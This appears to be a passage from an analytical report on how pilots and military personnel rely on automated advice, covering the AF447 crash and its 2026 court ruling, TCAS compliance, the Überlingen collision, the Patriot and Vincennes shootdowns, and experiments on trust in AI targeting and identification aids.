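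An experiment reported in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) supports this distinction. Sixteen working airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even though they said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

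Casner's team did not test the same pilots years earlier, so the study cannot measure how far any skill had faded. It also did not recreate a stall at 38,000 feet. The study suggests that more hours of ordinary hand-flying would only partly solve the problem. Pilots who must take over from failed automation also need practice in working out which instruments to trust.

Poor coordination made the problem worse. The captain had implicitly made the junior copilot his deputy before the senior copilot arrived, but never told the two of them together who was in charge. BEA thought that leadership then gradually shifted to the senior copilot, who had more experience. He was right that they should descend, but he mostly gave advice. When he took control at 2:11:37, the junior copilot took it back almost at once without announcing it. Near the end, both were moving their sidesticks at the same time.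 This is good evidence that they lacked a shared plan, but weaker evidence that better teamwork would have saved them, because the aircraft had already stalled by 2:11:37 and the captain's return did not lead to a recovery.

Mode confusion is the most speculative of these explanations. If the junior copilot believed that normal law still protected him, pulling back with full thrust would have made some sense. His colleague had mentioned alternate law, but no one can know whether he took it in. He may instead have feared flying too fast. Airline training had presented overspeed as a grave danger, and Airbus had warned airlines that pilots could mistake the shaking of a low-speed stall for high-speed vibration. The thrust levers were at idle by 2:12:02, which would fit that fear. In that case, he misjudged the aircraft's speed rather than its mode.

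The failure of the probes started the emergency, the junior copilot's inputs turned it into a stall, and nobody on board recognised the stall in time. These three points are well supported. The flight director, the silent stall warning and the change of control law plausibly made the stall harder to recognise, but it is impossible to say by how much.

### The criminal case

The courts had to decide whether Airbus and Air France had committed involuntary manslaughter. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but the companies later stood trial, and a Paris court acquitted them in April 2023. The court found imprudence and negligence but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025). Bir's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (2026) notes that the acquittal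 left the companies' civil liability in place.

Prosecutors had asked for that acquittal, but then appealed it and called for convictions. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court found both companies guilty and fined each the maximum of €225,000. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge criticising the lower court for overlooking "the existence of the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

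The Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) blamed Airbus for not providing a message that explained the failure to crews, not introducing a new stall recovery procedure before the accident, underrating the seriousness of losing airspeed, and being slow to inform airlines. It blamed Air France for inadequate training and for making too little use of its own crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

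AFP also reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", but Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* reports that the judges did not rule out pilot errors. They considered the crew insufficiently prepared for a very complex failure. In its list of the companies' faults, the court describes each one as an indirect but certain contribution to the deaths.

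The conviction is not final. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). Airbus said in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would ask the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, to review the legal questions.

Neither verdict settles the safety questions. The BEA investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign blame, so it could list the pilots' inputs among the causes without finding the pilots guilty. The appeal court could convict the companies without contradicting that list. The six faults the court found do not include the returning flight director bars or the logic that silenced the stall warning, but both matter to cockpit designers and would still need fixing if the conviction were reversed.

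### What can one accident establish?

A single well-recorded accident can prove that a failure is possible. The loss of Air France 447 showed that an airliner certified as safe could stop warning its crew of a stall because the stall had become too severe for its sensors. It also showed that the flight director could come back in a mode that encouraged a climb while the aircraft was running out of speed. One accident is enough to justify correcting such faults.

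One accident cannot show how often such accidents happen, whether automation makes flying more dangerous overall, or what this crew would have done with different training or displays. Thousands of flights cross the same storm belt every year without incident, mostly on autopilot. Researchers could test one display change in a simulator by giving some crews flight director bars that return by themselves and others bars that stay off until a pilot restores them. But the simulators of the time relied on data from within the aircraft's known flight limits, so they were better suited to testing how crews enter a stall like this one than how they get out.

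Hindsight makes the evidence look clearer than it was. Anyone reading the reconstruction knows that the aircraft stalled and can see its angle of attack, which the pilots could not see. The pilots had 46 seconds between the autopilot alarm and the continuous stall warning. To guard against hindsight, BEA asked whether another crew in the same position would probably have responded in the same way. The other flights suggest that many crews would also have been surprised at first and not used the procedure, but would not have climbed for so long. Many pilots who landed safely had doubted their own stall warnings, so the copilots would not have been unusual if they doubted theirs.

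## What do time pressure and danger do to reliance on automated advice?

Most of the experiments described so far gave people enough time to check an aid's advice, and none put anyone in danger. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to act on a recommendation and may die if it is wrong. Two plausible predictions about how time pressure and danger affect reliance contradict each other.

One prediction is that time pressure increases reliance, because checking takes time. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) adds that stress and competing tasks use up mental resources, which pushes people towards intuitive decisions. The other prediction is that danger reduces reliance, because people have more reason to check when a mistake could do more harm, and many would rather trust their own judgement when their life depends on the answer. Combat combines time pressure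 and danger, but researchers have mostly studied them separately.

### Less time to look

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task, using an aid that gave its own diagnosis. They varied how reliable the aid was and how much time people had. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

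More surprisingly, time pressure can also improve how well people perform with an automated aid. In an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller, people with plenty of time often ignored a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did at least as well as the aid. Later work suggested that time pressure helps this way only when the targets are hard to find.

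Relying more on an aid when time is short can be sensible. Suppose that a pilot's own judgement is right 90% of the time after 30 seconds of study but only 65% of the time after five seconds, and that the aid is right 80% of the time. The pilot should overrule the aid when there are 30 seconds to study the problem but follow it when there are only five. People in the drone experiment followed this general pattern, but when rushed they relied more even on an unreliable aid, which suggests that time pressure increased their reliance without making them better at judging when to rely on it.

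Time pressure can make people miss more of the automation's mistakes. In another experiment, participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Those given 12 seconds for each decision caught fewer of the wrong recommendations than those given 25.

In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (2007), Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues gave 93 regional airline pilots six scenarios and let them call up information until they reached a diagnosis. Under time pressure, the pilots looked at much less information and were right much less often. Time pressure had a worse effect when some of the information conflicted with the rest.

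The pilots settled for less evidence whether the first piece of information came from automation or from another source. This complicates the prediction about haste, because they were not turning to automation in particular. In a cockpit where an assistant usually provides the first information, the effect may look the same as trust in the assistant, but removing the assistant would not eliminate it.

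The pilots' confidence was also unrelated to their accuracy. Those who looked at less information tended to be more confident, so an air force could not identify hasty decisions by asking pilots how sure they were.

### A seventy-metre drop

Danger is harder to study because researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to it, so some have told participants a story about hazards instead. Perkins and colleagues (2010) found that people relied less on a route-planning aid when the story included more hazards on the road. Lyons and Stokes (2012) found that, in a military navigation task, people facing a higher risk of attack relied more on an automated tool than on a human adviser. But the human adviser gave no reasons and contradicted the record of past attacks, so people had good reason to ignore him whatever they thought of machines.

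Hoesterey and Onnasch wanted participants to feel physically at risk, so they built a test in virtual reality. The participant rides in a capsule to a tall mast, extends a ramp and walks out on it to reset a piece of equipment. Some atmospheric conditions will break the ramp unless the participant first applies the right protective coating. A participant who chooses wrongly may fall either half a metre or 70 metres.

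In one experiment with this test, 31 people had an aid that narrowed down the possible conditions, and 34 had an aid that named the condition and recommended a coating. All of them worked at both heights. The researchers described the aid as very reliable but told participants to verify it. Participants had to check two readings to confirm a dangerous condition.

People whose aid only narrowed the possibilities checked about the same amount at both heights, since they needed the readings to do the task. People whose aid recommended a coating checked less than the first group, but they checked more at 70 metres than at half a metre. They also took longer per trial at the greater height, roughly 43 seconds against 39. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.94 standard deviations at the low height to 0.69 at the high one. Danger made people rely less on the recommendation, but having one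 still reduced how much they checked.

The height affected how much people checked the aid, but not how much they said they trusted it. The height felt less risky as the session went on, so the extra caution might fade over a long campaign.

This is reasonable evidence that laboratory studies without danger understate how much people check, but it has two important limits. The aid never made a mistake, so nobody knows whether the additional checks would have caught one. The participants were also under no time pressure, so they could respond to danger by taking four more seconds, which a pilot under attack may be unable to do.

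### A machine that gives orders in seconds

Airline pilots already receive urgent automated advice about avoiding midair collisions from a system called TCAS. It sends radio signals that trigger replies from the transponders of nearby aircraft. It works out each aircraft's distance from the delay in the reply, which also contains the aircraft's altitude. From the change in distance, it calculates how soon the two aircraft will be closest.

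If that time becomes short, TCAS first announces traffic so that the pilots can look for it. If the danger remains, it issues a resolution advisory, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, with more time at higher altitudes. The advisory may be to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems exchange messages so that they don't both advise a climb.

Pilots should start to respond within five seconds. A normal climb advisory calls for 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and an aircraft that accelerates upwards at a quarter of the force of gravity reaches that rate in 3.1 seconds. An aircraft in level flight that gets the advisory T seconds before the closest approach, and whose pilot takes d seconds to react, therefore gains about

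25 × (T − d) − 39 feet,

where the 39 feet allow for the time spent accelerating. With 25 seconds left and a five-second reaction, the gain is about 460 feet. If the pilot first spends another 15 seconds verifying the advisory, it is about 85 feet.

This is why airlines do not want pilots to investigate an advisory before following it. *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, from IATA, the airlines' international trade association, calls an immediate and correct response essential, and pilots must follow an advisory even if it contradicts air traffic control. The rule makes sense for TCAS because an unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet usually does very little harm, but it would be much harder to defend for a recommendation to shoot.

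### What pilots did

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022), Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, examined how well pilots obey TCAS advisories. They used a year of radar recordings covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and could judge the pilots' response to all but 144.

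They judged each response in two ways. Under the strict method, pilots got credit only if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. The other method also gave credit if, after a five-second delay, the aircraft was approaching that speed at a reasonable rate.

| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Method that allows for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
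| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | Not separated | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict method counts a third of pilots as having flown the wrong way. Most of them were already climbing or descending fast when TCAS instructed them to level off, and were still doing so eight seconds later, but they had not decided to defy the system. The second method counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction, which is closer to what most people would mean by the word. IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* recommends that airlines use the second method to monitor their own crews.

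Even by the more lenient measure, only a little over half of pilots did what the advisory required. Compliance depended heavily on what they were already doing. About two-thirds of pilots complied when TCAS told them to level off, and in most of those cases the aircraft was approaching an altitude where the crew planned to level off. Pilots complied with 30% of advisories to climb and 34% of advisories to descend.

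Pilots in level flight, whom an advisory to climb or descend interrupted, were the least likely to comply. In these 38 cases, two pilots responded fully, 11 responded weakly, one went the wrong way and 24 did nothing that the radar could detect. Slow reactions do not seem to explain the inaction. Of all the pilots who had not responded to a climb advisory after eight seconds, 22 still had an active advisory after 12 seconds. By then, 20 of them were still doing nothing and two had started to go the wrong way.

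The study did not look into why pilots fail to follow advisories, so the reasons are unknown. One common explanation is that pilots see the other aircraft and decide it is no threat. If so, compliance should be lower at low altitude, where aircraft close more slowly, but SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports no significant difference between altitudes. Training may be a factor. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, only about 30% of training covers the rarer advisories in which the aircraft must cross the other's altitude. Pilots may also underestimate how often they do not follow advisories. A survey of pilots put the share not followed at about 11%, far below what the radar recordings suggest, though the two studies defined compliance differently.

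The few close encounters suggest that following advisories increases vertical separation. In seven where pilots correctly followed an advisory to climb or descend, the aircraft passed an average of about 460 feet apart vertically. In 26 where pilots did not respond, the average was about 280 feet. One of those pairs passed 24 feet apart vertically, although they may have been up to a nautical mile apart horizontally.

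Military pilots do not appear to follow advisories more readily than airline pilots. Pilots of "military and other" aircraft did not respond to 30% of 46 advisories, compared with 6% for airlines. The group is small and mixed, and some of those pilots may have been flying close to another aircraft on purpose.

These figures fit neither prediction well. Most pilots went at least partly in the right direction, and they complied best when the advice suited what they already meant to do. If time pressure made people follow whatever the machine recommends, nearly all pilots would comply with TCAS, since they have seconds to act and are required to obey. More would move against the advice if danger made people insist on their own judgement.

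Compliance is better in a simulator, where *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found full compliance in 68% of runs. A training programme improved compliance, while a change to the traffic display made no significant difference. Letting the automation fly the manoeuvre increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it in climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus offers a milder version of this automation, in which the autopilot or flight director helps the crew fly the advisory.

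### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 from Moscow and a Boeing 757 freighter were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses crossing at right angles. The night was clear, and RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* reports that the crews saw each other. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft and a late arrival at another airport.

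The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued an advisory to climb to the Tupolev's crew and an advisory to descend to the Boeing's crew. The Boeing's crew complied. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the advisory to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, unaware of the advisories, repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending.

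The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 13 seconds before the collision, according to the appendices to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency. Five seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS instructed its crew to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing 71 people.

Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet. If the Tupolev had stayed at 36,000 feet while the Boeing flew the same path, they would have missed each other by roughly that distance. The danger came from the two crews following different advisers. Following the same one would have been safe, and following neither might have been too.

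Distrust of a machine does not by itself explain the Tupolev crew's actions, because they had begun to descend before the advisory arrived and a human with a radar screen was urging them on. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU also blamed ambiguous international rules on how pilots should respond to advisories. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), published that month, describes an earlier case of the same conflict, in which a controller told a Boeing 737 to descend seconds before TCAS told the aircraft facing it to descend too.

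Regulators afterwards stated explicitly that TCAS takes priority. Fighter pilots may need a similar rule. In the Starsage trial, pilots could consult both a software agent and a human battle manager. A pilot with seconds to act should not have to work out which takes priority.

### Patriot and Vincennes

In March and April 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that three aircrew died, and that a third fighter bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it. The batteries also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That would make two of the 11 targets friendly aircraft, which matches the friendly-fire rate of 18% of engagements that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

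Patriot's computers classify what the radar detects, and MIT Technology Review explains that operators see the results as icons on a screen. Britain's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their battery's own communications equipment had not arrived. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

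According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the war and concluded that the system had too much autonomy, that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing which said that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft.

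Missiles were rare compared with friendly flights, which made the job harder. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for each of the nine missiles. A system that mistook only one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would have produced about as many false alarms as there were missiles. An operator who checked the icon on the same screen would not have been making an independent check.

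The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of mistake. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed an F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered data from the ship's Aegis combat system that showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code.

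One operator had reported a military code. Investigators thought the code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport, because the operator had left his equipment pointed there. Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending, and the investigators suggested that stress had led the crew to fit the data to the attack they expected. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

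The crew misread Aegis's data rather than rejecting its advice, since it had not recommended that they treat the aircraft as a civilian one. The system's design made the data easier to misread. Its large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so somebody had to compare successive altitudes on a small screen.

These cases show that people in danger can accept a wrong classification and can also misread correct data. They cannot show which is more common, or that danger caused either. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate that tracked the same airliner, judged that it was not a threat. The cases also suggest different remedies, because Patriot's operators needed more information from outside the system and the crew of the Vincennes needed a clearer view of the data their system already had.

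### How many recommendations can a pilot check?

A rough time budget shows how quickly checking becomes impossible in air combat. All the figures here are illustrative. Two aircraft 40 nautical miles apart, or about 74,000 metres, that close at 600 metres a second will meet after

74,000 / 600 ≈ 123 seconds.

Suppose that a proper check of a recommendation takes 15 seconds of full attention, and that flying, the radio and the radar take up half of the pilot's attention. Each check then occupies 30 seconds, so the pilot can complete about four before the aircraft meet. In general, with T seconds available, a share s of attention free and c seconds per check, the number of checks is

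N = s × T / c.

Four checks is a high estimate, because the pilot has to decide whether to shoot well before the aircraft meet. If the pilot must decide by the time they are 20 nautical miles apart, there is time for only two checks. If the assistant makes a recommendation every ten seconds until then, it will make about six. If one of the six is wrong, a pilot who checks two at random will probably miss it.

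The pilot can do better by checking a recommendation to fire before one to adjust the radar, because a mistake in firing would do more harm. The assistant could also make each check faster by showing the evidence behind its recommendation. If a check took five seconds instead of 15, the pilot could make six checks in the time two take now.

But each recommendation also has its own deadline. A 30-second check is useless for a recommendation that expires in 10 seconds, even if the fight will last much longer. When there is no time to check, the pilot can only follow the advice or ignore it, so the decision about whether to rely on it has to come earlier, in testing and training.

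### When the aircraft acts for itself

In some emergencies, even a pilot who wants to follow advice cannot. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, or fly into the ground because they are looking at a target, and they may not hear a voice telling them to pull up.

The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot, who can override the system at any time.

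In 2016 the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System saved a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out in a turn. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover, but no advice would have helped him while he was unconscious.

The system waits until almost the last moment to intervene. Its designers ranked avoiding harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. Intervening earlier would in principle prevent more crashes, but it would also interrupt deliberate low flying, and pilots might stop relying on the system and switch it off.

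This design works because the terrain is fixed and mapped, the same recovery is nearly always right, and an unnecessary pull-up does little lasting harm. Evading a missile meets some of these conditions, although the missile moves and its designers may have planned for the evasive maneuver. Firing a missile does not meet them, because nobody can undo a shot at the wrong aircraft.

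## How have military users behaved when an automated aid advised them?

The airline research suggests that pilots will follow an assistant too readily, but the few experiments with military users mostly found that people checked their aids or held back from following them. In the recent military experiments that included bad advice, however, about half of the advice was bad, and no air force would knowingly field an aid that unreliable.

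### A live flight and an F-16 simulator

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, studied pilots in a real aircraft during air combat manoeuvres. An autonomous agent appeared to be in control, but the researchers were simulating its autonomy. The pilots had to make sure the agent was flying safely while they worked on other combat tasks. The researchers recorded the pilots' gaze, head movements, workload, task performance and trust in the agent.

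In one study, pilots supervised an agent that flew while they did other tasks, with and without a system designed to help them divide their attention. With the system, they performed the tasks better, trusted the agent more and had a lower mental workload. This is encouraging, but more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. A pilot who gets more done while an agent flies may be dividing attention well, or may have stopped watching the agent. To find out which, researchers would have to make the agent fly badly now and then and see whether pilots with the system noticed sooner. The study also didn't test how pilots judge advice, which is a different job from supervising a machine that flies.

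Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, came closer to the problem of a combat AI assistant because they gave military pilots deliberately wrong advice. They worked for CAE, a simulation and training company, which paid for the study. Half of their 28 participants were pilots who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, on aircraft including the F-16, the F-35 and the Apache helicopter. The other half had little or no flying experience.

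Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes in an F-16 simulator, directing four drones from a tablet in the cockpit. Their job was to find and destroy enemy air defences hidden among decoys. Each mission had five suspected sites, and the tablet gave each site a score from 0 to 100%, based on the drones' combined sensor data. Under the rules of the exercise, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. Participants who doubted a score could open the readings from the individual drones. After they attacked a site or dismissed it as a decoy, they received a report on whether they had been right.

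The scores were all correct in one mission and all wrong in another. In a third mission the first three were wrong and the last two correct, and in a fourth the first three were correct and the last two wrong. (The paper's table of conditions gives a different order for two of the missions, but the trust ratings fit the order in its text much better.)

Participants followed a smaller share of the recommendations in the two worse missions, and their average trust was 2.4 out of 5, against 3.8 in the two better ones. So they noticed that something was wrong and relied on the tablet less. They still identified fewer sites correctly, so their growing distrust did not fully protect them. Because every mission included scores, the study cannot show whether the bad advice left them worse off than no advice would have, as bad advice seems to have done to the pilots with the icing aids.

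The performance results combine the pilots with the novices, so they show that people in a fighter simulator can be misled about targets, but not how often the experienced military pilots were. The pilots started out more inclined to trust technology, averaging 3.96 on a five-point scale against 3.58 for the novices. They were also about 17 years older on average, so their flying experience may not be the reason for the difference.

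Scielzo and Lin concluded that first impressions mattered, because trust stayed high in the mission that began well and low in the one that began badly. The design makes this hard to establish, because the mission that began well also had three correct scores out of five, while the other had two. Participants in the mission that began badly also had to steer around hostile boats. Either difference could have lowered their trust.

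### Accept, check or reject

*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence about first impressions. Of its 28 participants, 11 had served in the military, 13 had some aviation experience, and five had worked as pilots or sensor operators for drones, but none were fighter pilots. In a simulation, participants directed either four or eight drones to find survivors of a tornado in Houston and bring them supplies.

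Software suggested flight paths for the drones. A good suggestion led directly from a drone with supplies to survivors who needed them. A poor one might take the drone outside the search area or through smoke that could damage it. The suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes, so they were poor for half of each 12-minute mission. Nobody told the participants that the quality would change.

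The suggestions came in sets of two to four. Participants could open a set and look at the paths, or accept or reject it without looking. They opened 81% of the 841 sets before deciding. Without opening them, they rejected 96 sets and accepted only 23, less than 3% of the total. When they looked, they accepted good suggestions much more often than poor ones.

These participants were far more careful than the students in Skitka's experiment, who followed about two-thirds of the wrong directives. But checking was easy, because the software offered a set of suggestions every 94 seconds on average, participants had a minute to respond, and they could see on the map whether a path went through smoke. Hartzler and colleagues thought participants verified so much because they were not very busy. Doubling the number of drones did not change how participants responded to suggestions, but participants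 found the larger missions only slightly more demanding, so this was a weak test of workload.

Participants whose mission began with poor suggestions rejected more of the good ones over the whole mission than those whose mission began with good suggestions. Every mission had the same amount of good and poor advice, so the order of the advice is a likelier explanation for this difference than it was in the F-16 simulator. If a combat AI assistant makes an obvious mistake soon after takeoff, the pilot might therefore stop paying attention to it for the rest of the flight, even when it is right about a missile.

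### Cadets with seven seconds to look

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft and had either 10 or 7 seconds to classify each one as friendly or hostile, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.

After the cadet answered, a supposed team member usually offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. The cadet could then keep the first answer or change it. Each cadet did ten rounds. In the five easier ones, the picture showed enough of the aircraft for the cadet to work out the correct answer and so check the advice.

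The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%.

The civilians were also much worse at the task than the cadets, so military training may not explain why the cadets switched less often. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the civilians were right 52% of the time, about what guessing would produce, and the cadets were right 77% of the time. The civilians may have switched more often because they could not tell the aircraft apart, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, even from a doubtful source.

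Kahn and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores in a regression, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The same regression showed no detectable effect of people's background in AI or their attitudes to it. That makes it harder to argue that West Point's teaching about AI made the difference, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove the training was responsible. The cadets also took part three years later than the civilians, after AI chatbots had become commonplace.

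The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and it made little difference whether it was described as an AI or a person. Civilians of the same age paid little attention to either description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets were better calibrated. It does show that they cared about testing, which is sensible, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to accuracy. If pilots do the same, an air force will have to be very careful about what it tells them an assistant can do.

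### What the percentages count

The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people followed wrong AI advice. One set is about twice as high as the other because the two sets include different rounds.

| Measure, for the easier rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switches predicted by the regression, for rounds in which the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

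About half of the advice was correct, and nobody could make a commission error by following correct advice. Leaving out the rounds with correct advice roughly halves the denominator. For the cadets, that gives 20 switches in about 258 rounds, or 7.8%, close to the regression's 8.3%. The second row is the better guide to what happens when an aid is wrong.

Even that figure understates how often wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer, because a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI could not switch to it. If the cadets' first answers in the easier rounds were right 77% of the time, as in practice, then the wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 199 of the 258 rounds. Cadets switched to the AI's answer 20 times, or about 10% of the time.

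More seriously, the figures for algorithm aversion can include people who had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. But they counted a rejection whenever the advice was right and the person did not switch, even if the person's first answer was also right.

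The paper says that the analysis covers cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but it seems to include too many trials for that. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four-ninths of the experimental conditions had AI advice, so the total number of easier rounds with AI advice should be about

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524.

The analysis has 516. Most of the "rejections" must come from cadets who already agreed with the AI, unless it contradicted them nearly every time.

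If the AI was right in 258 rounds and the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, they already agreed with it in about 199 of those rounds. Subtracting these from the paper's 229 rejections leaves about 30 real ones out of 59 disagreements. By this rough estimate, cadets accepted about half of the corrections that would have helped them and about a tenth of those that would have hurt them, which is fairly good judgement for people with a few seconds to look.

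The estimate is sensitive to how often the first answers were right. If they were right 85% of the time, only about ten of the 39 disagreements would be real rejections. In either case, the number of real rejections is much closer to the 20 times that cadets followed wrong advice than to 229. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that aversion was the more common failing.

Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. This is a fair caution about the people who disagreed with the AI, but those who had no disagreement with it present a larger difficulty.

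### Judging strikes on a screen

*Black Box Warfare*, a larger study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, also reports aversion. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it online in July 2026. The team built a replica of an AI system that supports military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence that participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

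*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

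The result is evidence against the common assumption that officers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But preferring a human source is not quite algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement. An officer who suspects that the AI is more likely than a person to overlook civilians in a building has a good reason to hesitate, and whether hesitating is a mistake depends on how accurate the AI is.

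Comparing two sources also cannot rule out that officers rely too much on both. Suppose half of the strikes each source proposes are mistaken, and officers approve 80% of those from people and 70% of those from the AI. The officers are more sceptical of the AI, but even if they approve all its sound strikes, which make up 50% of its proposals, the other 20% they approve must be mistaken. They have therefore approved at least two-fifths of its mistakes. To measure automation bias, a study would have to plant errors that the officers could discover.

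Likewise, if more detailed explanations make officers as willing to follow the AI as a human analyst, that helps when the AI is right but is dangerous when it is wrong. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. That may be true, but Kahn and colleagues point to research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations increased misplaced trust. The two findings are compatible, because an explanation can help only if the person can use it to find an error.

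University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions, so nobody would die as a result of the participants' choices. This kind of survey can isolate the effect of the source, because researchers can vary who supplied the intelligence and keep the rest of the scenario the same. It is worse at predicting how many strikes an officer would approve in a war. Real consequences might make officers more careful, as the 70-metre drop did in virtual reality. Officers in a war might also be tired, angry or under pressure from a commander who wants more targets.

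The number of decisions matters too. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day, roughly 180 times the rate. An officer who reads one proposed strike carefully in a survey may not read the fiftieth of the day as carefully. A reader's comment at Schneier on Security quotes a passage from the study about reports that many Israeli operators in Gaza approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Neither the survey nor these reports establish how much checking operators did.

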